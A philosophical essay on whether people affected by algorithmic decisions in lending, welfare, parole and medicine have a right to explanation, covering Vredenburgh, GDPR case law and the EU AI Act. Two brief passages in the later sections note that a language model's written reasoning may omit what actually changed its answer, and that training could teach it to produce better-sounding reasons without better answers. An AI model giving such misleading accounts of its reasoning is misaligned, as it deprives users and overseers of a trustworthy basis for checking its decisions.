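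An economist might still study the model to learn why people fail to repay. If it gave low scores to people who had moved house often, this might be a clue that moving disrupts their income. Sullivan's link uncertainty would be a serious problem, because the pattern might come from the bank's earlier choices about whom to lend to. The final value would lie in understanding debt, and the economist could get what they needed from one careful study, without the bank ever explaining a decision to an applicant.

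Some researchers are interested in neural networks themselves, much as biologists are interested in cells. Boge makes an exception for these researchers, since the model is the phenomenon they study. How networks learn may well be worth understanding for its own sake. But the researchers can choose whichever networks are most informative, so they have no particular reason to explain the one that rejected someone's loan application.

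The same point applies to medicine. In the equal outcomes case, a patient who wants to understand their illness would gain little from learning that the model responded to a patch of the X-ray. They would learn more from a doctor's explanation of how the disease develops, which a doctor at either hospital could give. An explanation of the model adds to the patient's understanding of the disease only if the model relies on something connected with the disease.

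If human interests determine what is significant, as Kitcher holds, a credit model might still be significant because it affects so many people's lives. Citizens may want to understand the institutions that govern them, just as they want to understand their country's history. This is a plausible reason for some people to study how lending models work in general, but it doesn't require an explanation of each decision. Much of its appeal may also come from the wish to hold banks to account, which is a separate reason.

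People also want to understand what happens to them, even when they can do nothing about it. A widow may want to know what her husband died of, although the answer will not bring him back or affect anyone else's health. If satisfying that wish is good in itself, explaining a decision to a rejected applicant might be good for the same reason, provided the explanation is faithful. This reason is modest because it applies only to people who want to know, and a bank could satisfy them by answering those who ask. Most rejected applicants also have a more practical question: whether they can do anything to get the loan.

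## Explanations people need to plan around decisions and contest them

An applicant rejected by a bank might try to earn more, apply elsewhere or complain that the bank made a mistake. An explanation could help with any of these, even if it didn't improve the bank's decisions.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes how teachers in Washington, D.C., were fired without an explanation. In 2009, only 8% of the city's eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics. The city introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poor teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had been chosen. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh thinks nobody could justify it, and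 that the teachers had a right to an explanation.

### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what people and institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden on whoever has to respect them, so a right needs a justification:

1. People have a right to something if they need it to protect an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, and if providing it has a tolerable cost.
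2. People who cannot avoid an institution's power over their lives have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy".
3. Opaque decisions are a serious threat to this interest.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
5. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

*Conclusion:* People have a right to explanations from institutions whose power they cannot avoid.

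A cost is tolerable, in Scanlon's sense, if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to have one's interests considered when an institution makes its rules. Agency is the ability to plan around those rules, for instance by getting the qualifications for a job. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The Washington teachers could not object to what the model rewarded, work out how to improve their scores, or show that a score was wrong. Agency depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to train for years if an error that nobody will correct could undo the work.

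Premise 2 covers only institutions that people can't easily avoid. Someone turned away by a book club can join another, but nobody can opt out of the courts, and few people can do without a job or credit. Officials and managers in such institutions have power over people whose interests they often know little about. Vredenburgh argues that this power is legitimate only if the people under it can follow the rules and correct mistakes. For example, it is widely accepted that a state may punish people only if they had a chance to avoid punishment by obeying the law.

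The threat in premise 3 existed before computers. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. and later execute him without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh's argument therefore applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque models.

Critics might reject premise 4 by arguing that evidence of wrongdoing is enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test. Every employer rejected him without explanation, but a friend told him that his test result was "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that "red" might be evidence of illegality. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

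The reply only partly succeeds. Behm's father managed without an explanation because he had expertise, so the case could equally show that people need free legal help. Vredenburgh recommends both, and sees explanations as one of several protections that depend on each other, since an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one.

### What different explanations do for a loan applicant

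Vredenburgh distinguishes two kinds of explanation that institutions owe people. A *normative* explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people judge whether the rule is fair and whether the institution applied it correctly. A *causal* explanation gives the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it, which helps them plan.

One explanation may not serve both purposes. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points. Applicants get 1 point for each £1,000 of income and 3 points for each year with their current employer, and lose 15 points for a missed payment. An applicant who earns £30,000, has been in the same job for ten years and whose record shows a missed payment scores 30 + 30 − 15 = 45, so the bank rejects them. But the bank has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, who missed the payment.

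| What the bank tells the applicant | Does it help them plan? | Does it help them contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our system rated you as a high risk." | No | No |
| "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000." | Only if they can earn more without changing jobs | No |
| "You would have got the loan without the missed payment." | No, since they have never missed one | Yes, because they can show that the record is wrong |
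| "We count years in a job because people in steady work repay more often." | A little, since it shows that changing jobs has a cost | Yes, if they think the rule is unfair to people on temporary contracts |
| "People who change jobs for better pay usually lose more points than they gain." | Yes | No |

The statement about income is a true counterfactual explanation, since 45 + 30 − 15 = 60. But if the applicant changed employers to earn £45,000, they would lose the 30 points for years in the job, and their score would fall from 45 to 30. This is the problem in Buchholz's example. Vredenburgh therefore prefers general information about cause and effect in people's lives to counterfactuals about the model alone.

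This preference also helps prevent gaming. If a bank gave points for having an old credit card, an applicant who knew this might keep a card they never used, which would raise their score without making them more likely to repay. Telling applicants what helps people repay their debts encourages more useful changes. Applicants still need to know the rule, because a bank's model may give points for one way of becoming a better borrower but not for another.

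Another drawback of counterfactuals is that whoever provides them chooses which ones to include. Staying in the same job for five more years would also have brought the applicant to 60 points, but the bank mentioned only income. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, argues that such explanations increase people's power to get what they want but also give the explainer power over them. Some American child protection agencies use models that estimate the risk of harm to a child at home. Pamuk imagines such a model also listing what parents must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether the change made sense.

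Human officials make demands like these too, but parents can argue with a caseworker. Pamuk adds that people who follow a model's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. These are good reasons to offer people several counterfactuals along with the reasons for the rule, but weaker reasons to offer none, since parents who knew nothing about how the agency decides would be just as much under its power and would have less chance of keeping their child.

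### Shaping a life and giving consent

Two other arguments rely less on what makes institutions legitimate. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that institutions can undermine people's autonomy by using opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions, because people who do not know what caused a decision are less able to shape their lives according to their own goals. Knowing the causes shows people where they could intervene.

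An explanation can be useful even when nobody can change the decision. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) gives the example of a health insurer that refuses a request because of an existing illness. The patient cannot get rid of the illness, but can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Someone who learns that a decision was random, as in a lottery, can stop wondering what they did wrong.

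Vaassen's argument gives people a reason to want explanations, but it doesn't establish a right to them. A novelist could plan better if publishers explained every rejection, yet few people think publishers must do so. Vredenburgh limits this right to institutions that people cannot avoid, which is one way to decide when the reason is strong enough to support it.

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. When people agree to let a company use their data, neither side can foresee everything the company's algorithms will do with it. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from a schoolgirl's online activity that she was pregnant, and sent her coupons for baby clothes before her father knew. Kim and Routledge argue as follows:

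1. When companies may use data in unpredictable ways, consent is incomplete unless people have some assurance that they can trust the company.
2. A company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards is unique in helping to give this assurance.

*Conclusion:* A right to explanations after the fact uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

They distinguish a "remedial" explanation, which a person needs to seek redress for harm, from an "updating" explanation, which helps them decide whether to withdraw from the arrangement. Jamie Hansson needed a remedial one in 2019. When she and her husband applied for the Apple Card, his credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. The bank had denied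 one possible cause of the difference without telling her the actual one.

The word "unique" in premise 2 is the weak point, because a strict regulator or guaranteed compensation might reassure people just as well. The argument works best for people who knowingly gave a company their data. It applies less well to the Washington teachers, whose employer scored them, and to the many people who have never dealt with the agencies that rate their credit.

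### Whether institutions can give these explanations

Taylor accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations, but doubts that these reasons establish a right to them. For Taylor, a useful explanation identifies something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person's purpose. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That explanation might be enough for someone who only wants to know what to change. Someone who wants to know whether the decision was fair has to ask why loan history matters. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or may merely be more common among affluent people, in which case using it could entrench inequality.

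Taylor thinks a question like this often calls for a "reason explanation", which gives the motives of whoever acted. This leads to three difficulties. It may be impossible to identify what made the difference in a complex model. Asking for a model's reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. And a right to such explanations would require banks, hospitals and governments to be far more open than people ever required bank managers to be.

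Vredenburgh can answer the second difficulty, because a normative explanation doesn't describe anyone's motives. The bank only has to say what justifies counting loan history, and the model needs no reasons of its own. But if a network found the pattern by itself, the bank may not know what the pattern is, and so may not know what justifies using it.

Vredenburgh discusses this problem when considering the cost of explanations. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, few people could follow an accurate one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help them use these descriptions.

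A general description of how a system works can be enough to help people contest its decisions. An Australian government system looked for welfare overpayments, and treated each person's annual income as if it had been spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, and might require them to repay benefits they had claimed while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

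When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. This is part of the case for free experts. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as every employer rejecting people with the same diagnosis.

But Vredenburgh is too optimistic about explaining neural networks. The article treats explanations of complex algorithms as "both possible and cheap", since programmers can build a simpler model that imitates the original. These simpler models can be misleading, and SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing when used to answer some questions about a network's behaviour. The Australian method was easy to describe because people had written it as a rule.

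When nobody can describe a system accurately, Vredenburgh's answer depends on what is at stake. If an institution imposes serious harms or decides about entitlements, it should not use a procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to follow the rules. If it distributes benefits that people compete for, vaguer explanations may be acceptable, as long as they put everyone in an equally good position.

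### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that governments owe citizens public reasons, and a right to a general explanation of an automated system. They conclude that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also object that supporters of these rights demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

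The case of the bank that confused two people shows how a right to an explanation could be unnecessary. If a competent person reconsidered every rejected application from the beginning, they would probably find the mistake without an explanation. If the bank sent applicants their records, applicants could find it themselves. And a regulator trying to find out whether a bank discriminates would do better to compare its decisions across thousands of applicants than to read explanations one at a time.

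These alternatives work less well for scattered mistakes. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 people, 200 of them because of errors in their records that are equally common in every group. Comparing groups would not reveal these errors, and reconsidering every case would take 10,000 reviews to find 200 mistakes. If the bank told each person which entries had counted against them, most of the 200 could spot the mistake, because they know their own history better than an auditor. Sending people their records would achieve much of this, but someone who finds several errors in a long record may not know which one affected the decision.

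Explanations are harder to replace when a decision uses correct facts but wrong reasoning. Buijsman points out that people can disagree with how an institution weighed the facts, and need to know how it weighed them before they can argue against it. Information about a system's purpose and overall performance lets people object to the system as a whole, but an acceptable system can still make a bad decision about one person.

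Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Yet a right can be worth having because of rare cases. Most defendants may be guilty, but all of them have a right to a lawyer, partly because nobody knows in advance which ones are innocent. The strength of this reply depends on how much harm the rare mistakes do and how burdensome it is to explain every decision, so it is much stronger for prison sentences than for small loans.

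The objection that a right to explanation is impossible to satisfy is serious if the right is to an explanation of the model. Buijsman suggests that people need an explanation of the decision instead. A loan officer could use an opaque model to flag applications that need a closer look, and then decide for reasons the officer can state. If a bank instead lets an opaque model make the decision, its inability to explain the decision results from its own choice. That inability doesn't excuse the bank, just as shredding its accounts wouldn't excuse it from an audit. But if the opaque model is much more accurate, giving it a smaller role may lead to more bad decisions, and applicants would bear part of the harm.

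Vredenburgh's argument does not single out algorithms, since it covers any powerful institution that people cannot avoid. The objection has more force against laws that apply only to automated decisions. It also raises the question of why policies that affect everyone don't require personal explanations. A central bank may raise the cost of millions of mortgages based on an economic model that few people understand, and it does not owe each borrower an explanation. One difference from decisions about individuals is that an interest rate does not depend on facts about a particular borrower that the bank could get wrong. Vredenburgh would still want people to know the reasons for general rules, as when American agencies publish their reasons for a proposed regulation before inviting comments.

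Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise a different objection. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go along. For instance, an employer filling a new kind of job may recognise a good candidate without being able to say beforehand what makes one good, and might choose worse if every choice had to be justified by fixed criteria. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust may justify detailed explanations in particular settings. Vredenburgh's case still largely holds for taxes and welfare benefits, where the criteria are supposed to be settled in advance.

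### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people some of what Vredenburgh asks for. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which they have explicitly consented and decisions that a contract requires. In these cases, they can still express their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

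Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. As Kim and Routledge report, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR guarantees only a general description of the system, which a company could give before making any decision. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not legally binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a more flexible reading of the binding articles also supports a right to explanations after a decision.

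The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely sided with the broader reading in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal puzzling.

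The CJEU (2025) held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested the agency might tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Credit agencies cannot easily avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to another company. In 2023, the court ruled in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How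 much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The court therefore treats explanations mainly as a means of contesting decisions, and any help with planning is secondary. It suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result, but this may not reveal an error. The applicant in the loan example could learn that £15,000 more in income would have changed the result and still not discover the false record of a missed payment. To serve the court's purpose, the explanation would have to show which of the applicant's data the bank used and how each item affected the decision.

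Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that rate people's credit, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to a recital, the explanation is meant to give people a basis for exercising their rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

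*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is separate from those duties, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

Article 86 is narrower than Vredenburgh's proposal in that a bank could comply by describing the model's role and the main elements of its decision, without justifying the rule behind it. An applicant could then check whether the bank had the facts right, but would have less information for arguing that the rule itself was unfair.

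### Control when nothing turns out better

The explanations discussed so far are useful because they help people get loans, keep jobs or correct mistakes. To set these benefits aside, suppose two banks lend to the same people on the same terms and their customers end up equally well off, but only one bank explains its decisions. Buijsman holds that even if outcomes were exactly the same, it would matter whether people could steer them.

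People who can plan around a decision usually get different outcomes from people who can't, so to see whether planning matters apart from its outcomes, we need a case where the outcomes are the same. Suppose two applicants are refused a loan and both get one two years later. One learned what the bank wanted and worked towards it, while the other had no idea but got a pay rise that happened to be enough. They now have the same money and the same house. Many people would still say that the first applicant had something the second lacked, because the first got the loan through planning rather than luck.

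People seem to want control even when they know it makes no difference to their results. This counts against the sceptical view that they value control only because it usually gets them better results, and carry that attitude over to a case where it doesn't. Suppose a man discovers that a rich uncle secretly arranged every job he ever got, and that each was the job he would have got by himself. He is no worse off in any way he could measure, yet he might reasonably feel that his career was less his own than he had thought. This suggests that control over important parts of one's life has some value in itself, though it doesn't show how much, and few people would accept a noticeably higher risk of a wrong diagnosis to have that control.

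The case for control is stronger when an institution punishes people. Suppose a town fines drivers for speeding without posting the limit. Even drivers who would have ignored a sign can object that the town gave them no fair chance to avoid the fine. The opportunity to follow the rule has constitutive value because it is part of what makes the fine legitimate. This supports Vredenburgh's stricter standard for harms and entitlements. A bank that declines to lend is not punishing anyone, so the argument gives its customers a weaker claim.

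The signs state a rule but don't explain any particular fine. Knowing the rule is often enough to give people control over future decisions. A bank that published an accurate guide to its rules might give customers as much control as one that explained every rejection, as long as they could work out how the rules applied to them. Explanations of individual decisions matter more for correcting past mistakes, but the two banks in the equal outcomes case leave the same number of mistakes uncorrected.

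If control has final value, an explanation contributes to it by providing knowledge. Someone who presses buttons at random and happens to get what they want is not in control of the machine, because control requires knowing at least roughly what the buttons do. Such knowledge is therefore part of control and not just a way of getting it. The explanation is a means to that knowledge, and a published rulebook or a good adviser could provide it instead. A false explanation would not provide it, no matter how confident it made the applicant feel.

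An applicant who never opens the bank's letter still has some control because they could have opened it, just as a driver who never looks at the signs could have obeyed them. But if nobody could open the letter, the value of control would give the bank no reason to write it.

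## Whether a decision rests on good reasons

An applicant gains no control from an explanation that nobody can open, but the bank may still have treated them badly in how it decided. Suppose a school dismisses a teacher for having red hair, and discovers a month later that the teacher had been stealing from it. The school could now justify the dismissal, but many people would say it still wronged the teacher, because it did not dismiss them for stealing. Red hair is a standard example in English administrative law, where judges review the decisions of public bodies. According to *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, people need an official's reasons so that they can challenge what the official took into account. Courts check that officials considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, but let them decide how much weight to give each consideration.

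### Causes, motives and justifications

Someone who asks why a bank rejected them may want to know any of these:

- The *causes* of the decision are whatever produced it, whether or not anyone noticed them.
- A *motivating reason* is something that the decider took to count in favour of the decision and acted on.
- A *justifying reason*, which philosophers also call a normative reason, is something that really does count in favour of the decision, whether or not the decider thought of it.

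Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant who has missed two payments. The officer sincerely believes the missed payments settled the matter, and they justify the rejection if people who miss payments are much less likely to repay. But the officer would have approved the same application from someone in a smart suit. The applicant's clothes therefore helped cause the decision, although the officer never thought of them as a reason.

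Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that an effective explanation must give motivating reasons, which methods such as LIME cannot do. If a model refuses Steve a loan, LIME approximates the model with a simpler one, whose weights on income, debt and so on fit Steve's case but may not fit another applicant's. Babic and colleagues call the resulting explanation a rationalisation. At most, it gives facts that would justify refusing Steve.

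The biopsy model probably has no motivating reasons for a better method to find. A physician who treats a shadow as a reason for a biopsy will stop once they learn that it is a smudge on the scanner. The model's score rises with the width of the shadow, but nothing in the model concerns what biopsies are for, so the shadow is only a cause of the score, not a reason for it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) goes further and argues that algorithms make only predictions, not decisions. Large language models are harder to classify because they can write out considerations for and against an action and change course when a user objects. Even if this counts as acting for reasons, the experiments with hints showed that the reasons a model writes down may leave out what changed its answer.

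If a model has no motivating reasons, engineers can report what caused its output, and people can ask whether those causes would justify the decision, but there is no further motive for an explanation to reveal. The reasons have to come from whoever acts on the output, which is often fine. A thermometer has no reasons, but a nurse who gives a patient medicine because it reads 39 degrees does, and knows what the thermometer measures and why a high temperature matters. A physician who orders a biopsy only because a reliable model recommends it also has a reason, perhaps a good one, but it is the same for every patient the model flags, and the physician can add nothing specific to this patient. *Owning Decisions* uses the term "attributability gap" for a related worry, that a decision people make with AI support may not really be theirs.

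Babic and colleagues think people should ask for justifications instead of explanations. On their view, a reliable model deserves trust if there is a good enough ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms, even if nobody can explain the model. They imagine a formula for allocating donated organs that nobody should trust, even though it is simple and transparent enough for everyone to understand. It uses only accepted criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

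The example shows that understanding is not enough for trust, but also that people often need an explanation before they can judge whether a decision is justified. If the formula were an opaque network, nobody could object to the rule about sports cars until they had discovered it. Comparing outcomes across groups would reveal the rule only if someone thought to sort patients by their cars.

*Justifiability and AI* does not call for a justification of every output. Automated trades on a financial market don't each need one, but a patient refused a scarce treatment might have a right to one. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for a justification, as they apply for an appeal.

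### What deciders owe to the people they decide about

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, offer an account of how a decider can wrong someone by relying on an opaque system. They note that many scholars find it morally worse to make high-stakes decisions with opaque systems than with transparent ones, but that there is no widely accepted account of why. Their own answer is that deciders have "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Applied to a parole board that follows an opaque model, an argument of this kind has three premises:

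1. A parole board owes each prisoner proper consideration, which means weighing the relevant evidence, leaving out evidence that it would be wrong to hold against anyone, and giving the prisoner's interests their due.
2. A board that simply adopts an opaque model's output does not do this, and cannot tell whether the output reflects it.
3. A board that fails to give a prisoner proper consideration wrongs the prisoner, even if its decision is correct and nobody ever asks about it.

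*Conclusion:* Relying on an opaque model can wrong a prisoner whatever the outcome, and whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

Grant and colleagues discuss accuracy, ignored evidence and morally inadmissible evidence as separate issues. A model might be accurate for most prisoners but have no input for the stroke that left one of them unable to walk. It might also rely on the fact that a prisoner's father went to prison. That could be a good predictor of reoffending, but many people think a board should not keep someone locked up because of what a parent did.

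The duties also cover what a board does with the evidence. Suppose it refuses parole whenever the risk of a new offence is above 10%. Nine in ten prisoners at that threshold would not reoffend, so the board is treating one new offence as about as bad as keeping nine such people in prison. The board can defend or change this threshold without knowing how the model calculates risk. It cannot do this if developers trained the model to copy the recommendations of earlier boards, because the balance between freedom and safety is then implicit in the training data.

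The board might answer premise 2 by saying that it considered all prisoners when it chose the model. It tested the model for accuracy, compared its errors across groups, and removed inputs that it thought inadmissible. This answer is partly right, since few people think a judge must personally repeat every laboratory test. But removing a fact about a prisoner's father may achieve little if the model can infer it from an address. And a general test cannot show that the model took account of one prisoner's stroke. The board would have to check that itself, which it can do only if it still looks at each case.

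Anyone who defends premise 3 has to explain what is wrong when the decision is right. Suppose the board tossed a coin for each prisoner and, by luck, made exactly the decisions that careful hearings would have produced. It seems to have wronged all of them, including those it released. A sceptic can reply that the prisoners' whole complaint is that the coin exposed them to a serious risk of a bad decision. If the board had consulted an oracle known never to be wrong, the complaint would be much weaker. Some people would still want a human to have thought about their case, but others would not mind. So at least part of the wrong is the risk of a bad decision, which the accuracy-first view already covers.

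Grant and colleagues call a violation of these duties a "weighty consideration" against opaque systems, so other considerations could still outweigh it. Their argument also makes explanation less central than it first appears. A bank with a published formula could ignore relevant evidence just as badly as one with a neural network. The bank owes it to applicants to consider that evidence, and an explanation of its model helps mainly by letting the bank check whether it has done so.

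### The double standard objection

People who make decisions may not meet this standard either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had made a difference. A loan officer who favours people in suits may likewise be sincere but mistaken about the reasons for a decision.

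The law often doesn't require people to reveal their true reasons for a decision. Babic and colleagues point out that an American appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made errors, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. Juries don't have to give reasons at all. Peters reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that several researchers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. These researchers think people should accept simplified reasons from AI, since they accept them from each other without asking for a complete account of the causes.

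The objection is right that a full technical account is usually the wrong thing to ask for, as Krishnan's example of the firing neurons suggests. But the fact that people misreport their reasons does not justify the lower standard. The applicant in the wrong clothes has a complaint against the officer, and would still have it if machines were just as bad. Banks could hide applicants' appearance from their officers instead of asking less of their software.

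Peters replies that after people give a reason, they tend to regulate themselves so that their later thoughts and actions fit what they said. An officer who tells one applicant that missed payments matter more than income will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, and a colleague can point it out if they don't. A stated reason that was inaccurate at first may therefore become fairly accurate over time. In contrast, the weights in a LIME explanation of Steve's case don't constrain how the model treats the next applicant.

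This reply works better for people who make many similar decisions in front of colleagues, such as judges and loan officers, than for a juror who serves once. It also depends on how well people keep to their reasons, and the officer may go on favouring smart clothes without contradicting their stated reasons.

Another reason to ask more of machines in some settings is that their mistakes are less familiar than people's. People have long experience of human mistakes and have developed safeguards against them, such as rest breaks for drivers and second opinions for patients. Every copy of a network also shares the same faults, so a fault in driving software may affect a whole fleet on the same night, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people on one road. This justifies a stricter standard for widely used systems in dangerous settings, but gives little reason to apply one to a model that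 a single library uses to recommend books.

### Whether having to give reasons disciplines a machine

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to make decisions better and more just, to help people be heard and challenge decisions, to respect the agency of both the decider and the person affected, and to strengthen the decider's authority. They argue that the first purpose depends on human psychology. Someone who has to give reasons slows down, takes more care and avoids decisions that would be embarrassing to defend to colleagues or a higher court. This can happen even if nobody asks for reasons, because the decider knows that somebody might.

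An algorithm is under no such pressure. If a separate program calculates a heatmap after the biopsy model has produced a score, the heatmap cannot have improved the score. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think current methods also do badly at the second and third purposes and do well only at strengthening authority, which is worrying because a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision. The article cites a 2017 survey by Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach, which found that research on explanations that persuade users or win their trust had grown sharply, while research on explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or declined.

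However, a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that expecting to justify a judgement makes people more self-critical mainly when they know they will have to justify it before they make up their minds, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already decided tend to look for arguments to defend their decision. Requiring a letter after each rejection may therefore improve the letters more than the decisions.

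The claim about machines fits heatmaps better than it fits language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because on hard problems that reasoning can change the answer. Developers could also train a model to avoid answers that its stated reasons don't support. The model would feel no embarrassment, but the training might have some of the same effect. It might also teach the model to write better reasons for the same answers, and a reader might not be able to tell which had happened.

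Giving reasons can discipline the people behind a machine too. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that this effect is small, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that having to disclose how a system makes decisions gives organisations an incentive to understand and test it. It cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who complain that agency officials do not seem to understand the automated systems they have commissioned. An agency that had to publish its system's reasons would at least have to find out what they were. But this discipline affects the choice and design of a system, and does not make anyone think harder about a particular applicant.

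### When nobody asks

A jury's verdict is close to the case of the unread explanation. Jurors' reasons shape the verdict during deliberation, and jurors can usually state those reasons afterwards, but no court asks them to. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues treat juries as an exception to the duty to give reasons, because jurors already restrain each other's judgement by deliberating.

Suppose two loan officers rightly reject the same applicant, and nobody ever asks either of them why. The first weighed the applicant's record and could explain the decision, while the second copied the output of an opaque model and could not. The possibility of being asked may have made the first officer more careful, which is an instrumental benefit. If the argument from duties of consideration is sound, the officers also differ in something besides carefulness and results, because only the first gave the applicant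 the consideration that the bank owed them.

Suppose that software writes a true account of the model's calculations and saves it in a file that neither the second officer nor anyone else opens. The officer has still not considered the applicant, and the file doesn't make up for that. If considering the applicant is part of what makes a decision fair, it has constitutive value even if nobody ever finds out about it. But that value belongs to the consideration itself, and the explanation is evidence that it took place.

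Being able to explain a decision is imperfect evidence that it rests on good reasons. An experienced nurse who has watched a baby closely may sense that it is getting worse without being able to say why, while a careless official may have a fluent explanation ready for a decision that took ten seconds. Institutions ask for explanations partly because they have no better way to tell who has thought about a case.

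### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman suggests that people need an explanation of the decision, not of the model. On this view, an opaque model may be used in high-stakes decisions only if its output is not the decision itself or something close to it. The people affected would then have someone who has considered their case, and the institution would keep some of the benefits of an accurate model.

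Suppose a health insurer's model labels every claim "pay" or "reject", and an employee confirms or overrides the label. This arrangement fails Buijsman's test because, if a customer asks why the insurer rejected their claim, an employee who followed the model can only say that the model labeled it "reject". People also tend to follow such labels too often or too rarely.

Buijsman describes a different arrangement, from work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who also criticize the double standard. The model scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees treat the rest as complicated cases, assess them without AI, and approve many of them. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who has examined the claim and can give the reasons. The insurer also checks the automatic payments regularly to make sure the model is still accurate.

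Two medical examples work similarly. One system suggests which tests would do most to settle whether a patient has sepsis and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it from the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the woman went for further tests. This saved a lot of work and found more cancers.

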